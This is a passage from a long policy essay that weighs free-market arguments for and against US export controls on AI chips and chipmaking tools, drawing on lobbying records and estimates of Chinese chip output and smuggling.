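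The classical source for this position is Adam Smith, the economist whom free-market writers often treat as a founder. Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that protecting society from invasion is "the first duty of the sovereign". He also thought defence could justify interfering with trade. His example was the Navigation Act, a seventeenth-century law that kept foreign ships, above all Dutch ones, out of much of England's commerce. Many bulky goods could enter England only on English ships or on ships from the country that produced them.

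Adam Smith thought the Navigation Act was bad for business because fewer foreign traders would come to England's ports, so the country would pay more for imports and earn less from exports. He still called it perhaps the wisest of England's commercial regulations, since defence was "of much more importance than opulence". He also approved of how it weakened the Dutch, whose navy was the only one that could endanger England. This is an early version of the relative-lead argument, in which a country accepts being poorer to weaken a rival.

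The Navigation Act restricted shipping and imports, but eighteenth-century Britain also had laws much closer to tool controls. Parliament banned the export of equipment used to make cotton, linen, wool and silk, with a fine of £200, and punished anyone who enticed skilled workers to practise their trade abroad. In *Book IV* of the same work, Smith attacked these laws for promoting British manufactures "by the depression of those of all our neighbours". He blamed manufacturers who wanted to be rid of foreign competition.

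The two cases differ in purpose. Smith accepted a restriction that weakened a hostile navy and rejected restrictions that protected an industry. His distinction supports chip controls when their supporters talk about missiles, targeting or cyberattacks. It gives less support to Feith's argument that selling chips would help Chinese companies build stronger cloud platforms and win customers in third countries. That may be a good commercial reason, but it resembles the one behind the ban on exporting textile machinery.

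Free-market writers have also argued that Smith's exception is narrow. National Review (2023) pointed out that it leaves the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict trade. The Independent Institute's *Smith on Jones* reads him as backing shipping restrictions only against a specific and very serious threat of war. Petitt's *Adam Smith and the Navigation Acts* argues that a careful reading makes Smith look even more like a consistent free trader. These writers are mostly concerned with the Jones Act, which reserves American coastal shipping for American vessels. Chip controls fit Smith's reasoning better because they target the rival's own capability. Smith also did not require an actual war. He noted that England and Holland were bitterly hostile, but not at war, when Parliament passed the Navigation Act.

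### What a government owes to whom

Another argument is that an American developer who needs permission to release a model can complain that their own government has limited their liberty, but the Chinese government has no such complaint when it can't buy a chip, because the United States never owed it the right to buy one. Feith said that Americans have never understood free enterprise to mean selling their most sensitive technology to hostile powers. Warren, who wants much more regulation at home, agreed with him about this. She told the December hearing that, whatever people thought about AI regulation, she had not met an American of either party who wanted China's military to use American AI.

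This argument deals with the buyer and leaves out the seller. Nvidia is an American company, and its shareholders and employees can say that a licence requirement limits their freedom to trade. A supporter can answer that nobody's freedom includes arming someone who may attack their fellow citizens. This is reasonable, but it depends on how dangerous the sale is, so the supporter must return to the argument from defence and prove a threat.

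Most of the Chinese buyers are also private companies. Supporters commonly justify restricting sales to them by citing China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which makes civilian technology available to the armed forces. Turkel (2025), in *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*, gives a different reason. He describes how the Chinese authorities have used AI to watch and detain Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and notes that in October 2019 the United States restricted exports to several Chinese AI and surveillance firms explicitly because of human rights abuses. A libertarian can object to supplying equipment for such abuses even if no American is in danger. But this is a reason to refuse sales to particular companies, and the current chip controls cover all of China.

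### One rule at the chokepoint

Export controls fall first on very few companies, chiefly ASML, Nvidia and the handful of factories, mostly in Taiwan, that can make the best AI chips. Supporters can argue that regulating these few companies spares thousands of developers and start-ups from rules about what they build. Chip controls also avoid an objection to licensing AI models, which is that officials cannot foresee how people will use software. An official applying a chip control mainly needs to know how powerful the chip is and who is buying it.

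In his November 2025 testimony to Congress, Ball said many people regard the Dutch block on extreme ultraviolet machines in 2019 as the most important single obstacle to China making leading-edge chips. Since 2019, in his view, the United States has tried to deny China the best AI chips while leaving large gaps in the controls on chipmaking machines.

The most serious gap Ball described involves older ASML machines that use deep ultraviolet light. Chipmakers can use them to make both cheap, ordinary chips and chips advanced enough to fall under American controls. The Dutch government restricts many of these machines but lets certain Chinese firms buy some models, such as the NXT:1980i, to make ordinary chips. He said the machines then end up in storage or on more advanced production lines. By his account, every AI chip that companies like Huawei produce depends on them, and so does the high-bandwidth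 memory that AI chips need.

American toolmakers face tighter limits than their foreign competitors. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA mostly cannot sell their advanced tools to Chinese chipmakers, but Tokyo Electron of Japan can sell tools that do the same work. Sales in China by Tokyo Electron and other foreign toolmakers jumped after the American controls began. Ball called this "the worst of both worlds", because American companies lose the revenue and China gets the tools anyway. Chinese firms can also buy many of the specialized parts for these machines, including some for extreme ultraviolet machines, and use them to rebuild the equipment themselves.

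Ball wanted to start by asking allies to adopt matching controls, as American diplomats have done since 2022 under both Biden and Trump. If this did not work soon, he said, it would be essential to restrict foreign-made tools through the foreign direct product rule. He left open whether to also stop China from gaining a large share of the market in older chips. He compared the risk of China gaining that share to its control of rare earths, since cars and appliances need older chips and a shortage could halt their production.

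He warned that chip controls put Nvidia's and AMD's base of developers at risk, and that unilateral US tool controls could harm American toolmakers and help foreign ones. These risks make a stronger case for joint tool controls than for chip controls. If allies adopt the same rules, China loses the tools and American toolmakers stop losing sales to Japanese rivals, but no similar agreement would protect Nvidia from Huawei.

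Ball's testimony also casts doubt on the idea that a chokepoint needs only one narrow rule. A block on one machine led him to ask for controls on older machines, foreign competitors' tools and individual parts. Feith urged the Senate to pass six bills that he called interlocking, on subjects from cloud computing to the copying of American models. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, argues that chokepoints on compute cannot work without pulling "ever-expanding parts of the digital economy" into the controls. The remote access rule that took effect in November 2026, for example, affects chip sales to data centres around the world. American software developers still escape most of these controls, so the argument for a narrow rule holds for them, but the number of other businesses under the controls keeps growing.

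A chokepoint also works only if the buyer has no good substitute. The woollen manufacturers of Adam Smith's day claimed that nobody could make fine cloth without English wool, so banning its export would give England almost the whole trade. Smith replied that fine cloth was made entirely from Spanish wool. Extreme ultraviolet machines have met this condition so far, because only ASML sells them. AI chips meet it less clearly, because Huawei makes weaker ones and is trying to improve them.

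### Who makes money from the controls

Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, blames the controls on China hawks and on leading AI labs that want protection from competition. He is right that some American companies stand to gain.

Miller (2025) explains in *Trump's Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports* that each control hurts one part of the industry and helps another. Tool controls reduce toolmakers' sales but help chip companies by slowing their Chinese competitors. Chip controls reduce Nvidia's and AMD's sales but help American cloud companies, because Chinese rivals such as Alibaba's cloud business then have worse chips to rent out. Chip controls can also help American AI labs, because their Chinese competitors have less compute and, when chips are scarce, the chips that don't go to China are available to American labs.

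Microsoft's record fits this explanation well. It opposed Biden's diffusion rule, which would have limited where American cloud companies could build data centres. In 2025 it supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Its opposition to the diffusion rule, the stricter of the two, would be harder to understand if it had cared only about keeping compute from China. Amazon also supported the act. According to Miller, hardly any companies had publicly backed earlier export controls, even those that stood to benefit. He attributes the change to several years of chip shortages and to fear of Chinese cloud companies equipped with the best American chips.

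The AI labs are less consistent. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and for limits on China's access to chips, both of which would help its business. Anthropic has backed chip controls for several years, according to Miller, but it also endorsed SB 53, California's law on the safety practices of large developers. Both companies gain from chip controls but disagree about regulation, so commercial interest can explain why a lab supports the controls, but not why some supporters also oppose AI regulation.

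Investors in defence companies, such as Andreessen Horowitz, which has backed the weapons maker Anduril, could also profit from rivalry with China. But a government worried about China can buy more drones whether or not Nvidia sells chips there, and there is little public evidence of defence investors lobbying for chip controls. Some technology investors might lose from the controls, since many American start-ups build their products on free Chinese models.

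The best-documented lobbying has been against the controls. In 2025 the White House joined Nvidia in opposing the GAIN AI Act and lobbied against it, according to Miller. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), citing Politico, reported that in September 2026 the two companies were asking the White House and the Commerce Department to get the chip provisions out of the next defence bill. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct a nearly $10.5 million effort through the Semiconductor Industry Association to preserve the industry's ability to sell to China.

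This spending has not stopped the bills, partly because of a scandal. Members of Congress have been asking about smuggled chips, Nvidia's sales to the Singapore-based company Megaspeed, and Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Huang says he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China and that he gave the former executive no confidential information. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws* (2026) predicted as early as 10 November that the allegations would help the legislation. Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) quotes an advocate for AI safeguards who puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures will pass as high as 65%.

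None of this shows whether the arguments are correct. If Anthropic profits when Alibaba has fewer chips, readers have good reason to check what Anthropic says about China's need for them. Huang's claim that the world should build its AI on American technology deserves the same check, because he sells that technology. But whether 40 more units of compute would let China catch up depends on how China would use them and what it could get elsewhere. Warren accused Huang of putting profit before national security, and Mueller accuses the labs of seeking protection. Both could be right about the motives without that changing the effect of the controls.

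### Why chip companies no longer go along

Chip companies fought export controls less during the Cold War than they do now. The United States restricted a wide range of sales to the Soviet Union and China, and companies could do little to loosen the rules. Bloomfield and Gordon, law professors at Fordham and Vanderbilt, think this was partly because the companies depended on the government for money. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65% of American research and development, and businesses paid for 33%. NASA and the Defense Department were the only buyers of semiconductors for the first four years that companies made them. Companies that lost sales in the East still had a generous customer in the US government, and they did not want to antagonize it.

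By 2024 businesses funded 75% of American research and development, and the federal government funded 19%. Federal purchases bring in less than 1% of sales at companies such as Micron, Microsoft and Qualcomm, while Chinese orders made up more than a fifth of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022. Bloomfield and Gordon therefore describe export controls as a tax on the companies that the United States relies on for its lead. The chief executives of Nvidia and Micron went with Trump to Beijing in May 2026.

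This account explains why the controls keep changing. A president tightens them for security reasons, the companies object, and he loosens them again. Bloomfield and Gordon say that Trump reversed his early restrictions after months of pressure from Huang. The account doesn't explain why anyone wanted the controls, and the figures cover only the companies' side of the relationship. Cold War firms may also have accepted controls because the Soviet threat seemed more serious, or because the Soviet Union was never going to be a large customer.

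They propose combining stricter controls with research tax credits for the industries that lose sales. Companies would then have less reason to fight the controls and could keep investing in new technology. They partly accept the objection that this would be a handout to some of the world's richest companies. The proposal is also difficult for opponents of AI regulation, many of whom dislike industrial policy almost as much as regulation. If the controls can last only with subsidies, a supposedly narrow exception to free trade also requires the government to spend money on favoured industries.

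### Investors and China hawks

Technology investors and China hawks often sound alike about AI, which can make them look like a single coalition. The investor Marc Andreessen said on a 2023 podcast that officials in Washington were generally hostile to technology companies until he brought up China. The same people would then say that American AI companies needed to succeed (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*).

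Andreessen's remarks show that he knew the subject of China was useful to his industry, but not that he was insincere. He also said that competition with China mattered more than the domestic debates. But he was talking about letting American companies get on with their work, and he did not ask for chip controls in the remarks Mollman reports. His firm used China in the same way in its 2025 proposals to the White House and also left out chip controls.

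Technology investors and nationalists on the right often disagree about chips. David Sacks, a venture capitalist before he became Trump's AI adviser, argued for selling China as many chips as possible so that Chinese companies would remain "addicted" to American technology, as Miller describes it. On the other side, the GAIN AI Act's supporters on the right included Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and Oren Cass, who runs a think tank that criticizes free-market economics. Senator Jim Banks promoted the act on Steve Bannon's programme as "an America First amendment". These supporters are mostly nationalists who are comfortable with government intervention. They can work with technology investors against China in general, but their support for chip controls doesn't come from a belief in permissionless innovation.

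Some support also comes from people with no obvious commercial stake, including most of the Republican voters who support the chip bills. Stuttaford's *Nvidia* (2026), an article in the conservative magazine National Review, called the government's plans to further limit Chinese companies' remote use of American chips "good (and overdue) news". Commercial interests explain the positions of Microsoft and Nvidia well, but they don't explain the views of these voters and commentators well. Nvidia also lobbied the Trump administration, which in 2025 most clearly combined opposition to AI regulation with support for export controls, to allow more chip sales to China.

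## Why do other opponents of AI regulation reject chip controls, and what does the evidence show?

Most free-market critics of chip controls also want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, but they disagree with the method. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made their case to a House subcommittee on 8 April 2025. Eleven weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that competed with leading American ones at a lower cost.

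Thierer (2025) said he was stunned by how fast China had caught up. Ten months earlier, he had told another committee that America was lucky not to have to worry yet about a surprise from China. He concluded that the United States would not "bottle up all Chinese AI advances" with analogue-era export controls. Someone who thinks that controls delay some Chinese advances could still agree with that claim. In an essay attached to the testimony, he also said it was too early to know whether Chinese developers had learned to build leading models with less compute.

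Thierer wanted America to "race ahead" instead. He asked Congress to support open-source models, a more competitive energy market and the immigration of skilled engineers. He also asked it to override or pause the nearly 1,000 state and local AI proposals then pending. He rejected costly industrial policy, saying, "We won't beat China by copying China." A supporter of chip controls could accept almost all of this, since none of it requires selling chips to China. Critics of the controls also need to show that the controls do harm or achieve too little.

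### Lost sales and research

The most common argument is that American chip companies need foreign sales to fund the design of new chips. A company spends heavily on each generation before selling any, so the more customers it has, the more it can spend on the next one. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) argues that American customers alone cannot pay for this. Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* quotes Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute making the same point in spring 2025. He said that if American companies lose foreign revenue, they cannot invest in research, and then "we're going to start falling behind."

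In *Government control of chip sales has a shocking downside*, Moore (2026), an economist who co-founded the pro-growth group Unleash Prosperity Now, says the controls cost American chipmakers $50 billion in sales every year. At profit margins of 70%, that would be $35 billion in profit and about $7.5 billion in corporate tax. He calls this the "Doomer Tax" and blames AI companies, led by Anthropic, that fear Chinese competitors. He compares them to an airline asking the government to stop Boeing from selling planes to a foreign rival.

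Moore gives no source for the $50 billion, and the figure depends on China letting its companies buy that much. ITIF cites a smaller but more reliable figure, the $5.5 billion loss Nvidia reported after the US government required a licence for its H20 chip in April 2025.

The best evidence on costs comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a paper by economists at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts. They collected the dates on which BIS put 732 Chinese companies, universities and other institutions on its restricted lists. They then used supply-chain data to find these institutions' American suppliers, and compared the suppliers with other firms of similar size in the same industry.

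When BIS listed a customer, the supplier's share price fell by about 2.5% more than overall market movements would have predicted. Affected suppliers lost an average of $857 million in market value, or $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profitability and employment also fell, and banks lent to them on tighter terms. The suppliers also dropped some Chinese customers that were not on the lists, probably because they feared those customers would pass the technology on. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not replace the lost business with new customers at home or in friendly countries. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a later paper by three of the researchers (Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli), shows that the damage also reached savers, through lower returns at mutual funds that held the affected shares.

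This is strong evidence that export controls hurt American suppliers, but it doesn't show that they reduce research. The affected firms did not significantly cut capital spending, which Crosignani and colleagues take as a sign that the firms' long-term opportunities had not changed much. But capital spending covers buildings and equipment, not researchers' salaries. The estimates cover listed customers in many industries, and the data end around the time the broad chip controls began. A supplier of ordinary components in 2019 may have had much more trouble finding new customers than Nvidia has had during the AI boom.

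Nvidia has kept growing. The research group Epoch AI estimates that it sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025 and will ship 5.9 million in 2026. When factories are full, a chip that China cannot buy goes to another customer, and Nvidia loses little. The argument about lost revenue is stronger when factories have spare capacity, or when export sales would persuade manufacturers to add capacity. Smuggling reduces the loss further, because Nvidia or one of its customers has already sold each smuggled chip. Critics therefore cannot claim both that most of the banned chips reach China anyway and that American firms lose nearly all the revenue from them.

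### Whether the controls built up Huawei

Critics also argue that the controls help the Chinese chip industry. A Chinese AI company that can buy from Nvidia has little reason to use Huawei's weaker chips and less mature software. If the United States blocks those purchases, the company becomes a dependable customer for Huawei, which gains money and experience to improve its products. James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform (ATR) says, "Export controls didn't stop China's progress — they subsidized it." In its summary of his article, ATR says that China has spent more than $150 billion on subsidies and that Huawei now produces "near-frontier" chips at scale.

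The study of listed companies supports part of this argument. Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese companies on the lists formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and that these companies' suppliers outside the United States earned more. ASML, for example, sold more machines to listed Chinese companies until the Dutch government intervened.

It is harder to know how much of China's investment the controls caused. Moore presents China's $47.5 billion (344 billion yuan) semiconductor fund as a response to them. But China wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls. ITIF notes that the government put 139 billion yuan into a similar fund in 2014 and 204 billion into another in 2019. The latest fund is about two-thirds bigger than the 2019 one, and the controls may explain some of that increase.

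Huawei has also made less progress than these critics suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will nearly double its output, from 800,000 AI chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would have as much processing power as about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, while Nvidia's own 2026 output would equal 23 million H100s. Huawei would thus produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, or 6% at the top of the estimate's range. Its best chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as powerful as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

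Some of Huawei's earlier success also depended on foreign parts. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, showed processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled many such parts, and Epoch AI expects its stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

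Other Chinese companies are also improving. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports that Iluvatar CoreX's new chip beat the H200 on selected measures in the company's own tests. Those results are some evidence of the design's quality, but the number of chips China can make is the bigger problem.

Huawei is held back mostly by a lack of advanced lithography machines and memory, so its weak output is better evidence for tool and memory controls than for chip controls. This fits the position of ITIF, which wants to keep the restrictions on chipmaking tools that the United States agreed with Japan and the Netherlands. ITIF argues that "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." Like Dean Ball, it opposes heavy AI regulation and wants tool controls. Moore goes further and opposes the MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking tools now before Congress,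 although he accepts that national security sometimes justifies export controls.

Huawei's shortage also weakens ITIF's case against chip controls. Huawei cannot make enough chips to supply all the Chinese companies blocked from buying Nvidia's, so some have to go without. If it could, those companies would switch suppliers and the controls would achieve little.

### Keeping China on American technology

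David Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have argued for selling to China so that developers there keep using American technology. Their argument depends on CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use to program its chips. Moving to Huawei's chips means adapting those programs to CANN, a less mature system. As more developers use CUDA, it gains more tools and skilled users, which makes Nvidia's chips more attractive to the next buyer. If the United States cuts off Chinese developers, they will build tools and expertise for CANN instead, and Huawei can then sell the improved system around the world.

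On this view, China's dependence on American chips also gives the United States leverage, because China has to worry about losing them. But the leverage is only useful if the government is prepared to stop sales, which means using export controls. Someone who defends chip sales as leverage therefore cannot reject all export controls on principle. Each time the government stops sales, however, it also gives China a reason to find another supplier.

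The H20 provides a partial test. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of these chips before the United States restricted them in April 2025. When Washington allowed sales again that summer, China restricted H20 imports. In January, after Trump had approved sales of the stronger H200, Invezz's *US approves Nvidia chip sales but China hesitates* (2026) reported that Beijing was also reluctant to let companies buy that chip and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero. Nvidia has since stopped selling China the H200s it had licences for.

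Supporters of the controls see Beijing's discouragement of purchases as proof that China was never going to depend on American chips. CNAS's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), a letter from a Washington think tank, replied to a columnist who had called each exported Nvidia chip "a new point on the board" for American software and values. CNAS argued that customers in a free market may get locked in to a product, but that the Chinese government has had a policy of replacing American suppliers for decades. Sacks's side can answer that Beijing learned not to rely on American chips from the sudden ban on the H20. Beijing would discourage purchases under either explanation, so its doing so doesn't show which one is right.

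China is also divided about what to do. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a group of Chinese commentators who want to buy the best American chips so that China doesn't fall behind. In July 2025 even the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran an interview acknowledging that the chips China could buy were not good enough to train the largest models.

Chinese developers still seem to depend heavily on Nvidia, though how heavily is unclear. When DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, it said it had optimized the model for Huawei's chips, and Reuters later reported that it had used them for some of the training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* points out that "training" covers several stages, and that Huawei didn't say which ones used its chips. The most expensive stage, in which a model learns from trillions of words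 or word fragments, may still have used Nvidia's.

### What officials can know

Free-market critics also doubt that officials can run a chip market well. Moore says politicians and bureaucrats have decided they can manage the chip trade better than the market, and complains of their "shifting definitions" of restricted technology. ITIF objects that Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the rules, and the government then penalized it for doing so by changing them. Reason quotes Mittelsteadt criticizing the diffusion rule's limit for AI models, arguing that a lot of training does not by itself make a model "intelligent or risky."

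The H200 shows how difficult these judgments are. Nvidia advertises its newer Blackwell chips as up to 30 times better than the H200 at running AI models. But the Institute for Progress, a think tank that warns against large sales, found in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that the two perform nearly equally per dollar on many such tasks. For training, the H200 gives about 70% as much performance per dollar as a top Blackwell chip if developers use eight-bit numbers, but only about 20% if they can switch to four-bit numbers. So an official deciding whether the H200 is too powerful to sell has to guess how AI companies will train their models next year.

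The number of chips may matter more than their power, since buyers can link many weaker ones together. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the important question was whether China would get a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million. The January 2026 rule caps the quantity, but IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the cap could allow up to a million. A million H200s would have more processing power than all the AI chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

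These problems count against the current rules, but narrower rules would require officials to know more. ITIF wants to keep advanced AI technology from the Chinese military while allowing sales to the rest of the country. Officials would then have to know who will use each chip, whereas a ban on all Chinese buyers requires them to know only which buyers are Chinese.

Chip controls have proved hard to enforce. McGuire (2026) describes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* how the data-centre company Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a newly created Singapore company took it over. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but it went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Its suppliers did not need a licence, because on paper it was not Chinese.

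Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on its own "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies kept supplying it. McGuire suspects that one of them was Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. US rules did not stop companies from selling chips to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States. A free-market critic can fairly say that officials missed all this, but Huang says he missed it too, so leaving the matter to the market would not obviously have been better.

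### How many chips reach China anyway

Nvidia now accepts that some of its chips have reached China illegally. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Huang admitted this during 11 hours of questioning by members of Congress. The next day, he told the Senate that Nvidia chips were being smuggled and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (The Straits Times, 2026). McGuire says Huang gave no clear answer on how many chips went to Megaspeed, and that the total number diverted is still unknown.

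Researchers have had to estimate the total indirectly. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, though CNAS warned that the data were probably unreliable.

In a fuller estimate in April 2026, Epoch AI calculated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total AI compute. It was 90% confident that the true figure lay between 290,000 and 1.6 million. It used two methods, counting chips that had gone missing from legal supply chains and estimating how many smuggled chips dealers in China were selling.

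The range is wide mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of it. Publicly known allegations add up to the equivalent of about 282,000 H100s, and two cases make up nine-tenths of that. One involves employees of the server maker Supermicro, and the other chips that seem to be missing from Megaspeed's data centres. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

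Trade statistics provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* says the difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

On 4 December 2026 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published a larger estimate based partly on the same kind of data. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, about five times the estimated capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there. Taiwan records where it first ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so servers that pass through Malaysia or Indonesia produce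 this kind of mismatch.

The figures include ordinary servers that China may buy freely, so the mismatch alone does not prove smuggling. Nanos and colleagues identify AI servers by price. Servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, and they say only AI servers cost that much. They estimate that this trade is worth $11 billion or more in 2026. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and they believe even more chips reach China through the United States.

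These estimates suggest that smuggling has considerably weakened the controls' effect but not eliminated it. The Carnegie Endowment cites an IFP estimate from late 2025 that China would buy more than two million chips in a year without restrictions. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s in 2024 and 2025 combined. Smuggled chips can also cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so the controls make compute more expensive even for companies that get around them.

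### A wide gap in compute, a narrow gap in models

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to customs and production data in Epoch AI's summary. China's smaller share does not seem to come from a lack of buildings or electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States. That gap is much smaller, although these figures cover every kind of data centre.

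The largest individual sites also differ greatly in capacity. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the biggest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye counted the site's cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then estimated how many Huawei chips would fill them. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

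China's best models trail America's by much less than its data centres do. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that the best closed models had already achieved. On 3 December the leading Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which compared models by the length of task they can complete, put the gap between open and closed models at about four months in September.

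| What is compared | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI compute since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| 2026 chip output, in H100 equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) | Epoch AI |
| A leading AI data centre | About 14 times Horinger (Colossus 2) | 81,000 H100 equivalents (Horinger) | Cottier and Bye |
| Best model on 3 December 2026 | Leads | 93 days behind (open-weight models only) | Raschka |

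The figures for models have their own problems. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of benchmarks to compare models from different periods, because each benchmark reflects what mattered when its designers wrote it. Raschka's figure also leaves out China's closed models and any American models that companies have not released. Still, his comparison shows that compute alone does not determine a model's performance. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, although Amazon has far more access to Nvidia's chips than Chinese developers do.

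A company with limited compute can concentrate it on one good model, follow methods that others have already tested, and train on the outputs of stronger American models. It may then have little compute left for other work. Carnegie Endowment notes that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research, not for training or running its public models. Companies also need chips to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though lower prices and weaker demand could also explain much of that difference.

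Large chip sales to China could quickly change the balance of compute. In December 2025 IFP estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips made in 2026. If China could buy as many H200s as it wanted, this lead would shrink to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on how many it bought and whether American companies used four-bit numbers. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

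These are estimates of what could have happened, and China did not buy anywhere near this many H200s. Assuming no smuggling also makes the American lead look too large. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 480,000 H100s into China in 2025. The same amount in 2026 would equal more than half of Huawei's expected output.

### Why both sides cite the same facts

More than four years after the October 2022 rule, the best Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, which Thierer and other critics can cite as a sign that the controls have failed. Supporters can answer that Chinese companies have kept up by using American chips that they smuggled in, rented abroad or bought before the rules tightened. In their view, the controls need fewer loopholes, and Chinese models would have been even closer to American ones without them.

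Reason presented R1 as proof that banning powerful chips had not stopped DeepSeek. But DeepSeek said that it had trained the underlying model on the H800, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. R1 therefore shows that a Chinese company could build an excellent model with chips that the 2022 rule allowed, but it is much weaker evidence of what a tighter rule would have done.

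Chinese developers' statements support the view that chips matter. According to CNAS, DeepSeek's founder said that chip controls were his company's biggest constraint. He had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective, although a company that wants more chips might exaggerate the harm of going without them. CNAS describes the controls as a "speed bump" and not a "brick wall", meaning that they delay Chinese developers without stopping them. The value of that delay depends partly on how soon AI becomes far more powerful.

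The evidence rules out some of the stronger claims on each side. Huawei has not replaced Nvidia, so the controls have not yet created the full substitute that some critics describe. The controls also have not kept China from building models close to the best American ones. It is much less clear how far behind China would be if enforcement were perfect, or how much compute it would have under free trade. To answer that, researchers would need to know how much compute went into each leading Chinese model, and how much of it was smuggled or rented. Chinese companies rarely disclose this, and most published estimates of smuggling leave out rented chips.

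The November 2026 rule on data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies may provide better evidence. Nanos and colleagues say it is already having an effect. Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and data-centre operators with Chinese customers are trying to sell their chips. If Chinese models fall further behind over the next year or two, the supporters' explanation will look stronger. If they don't, it will be harder to argue that rented American chips kept them close, unless increased smuggling has made up the difference.

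## Are chip controls an unstated exception for catastrophic risk?

Chip controls restrict sales before anyone has shown harm, yet some opponents of AI regulation support them. The record doesn't quite support the suspicion that these people believe AI could be catastrophic but admit it only when the subject is China. Defenders of permissionless innovation have openly accepted restrictions in advance to prevent catastrophic harms for at least a decade, and Adam Thierer, the best known of them, has connected that exception to export controls. The most common argument for chip controls, that the United States should stay ahead of China, doesn't depend on catastrophic risk. But some supporters do appeal to catastrophic dangers, and they have trouble explaining why those dangers should justify restrictions only on China.

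### What the exception allows

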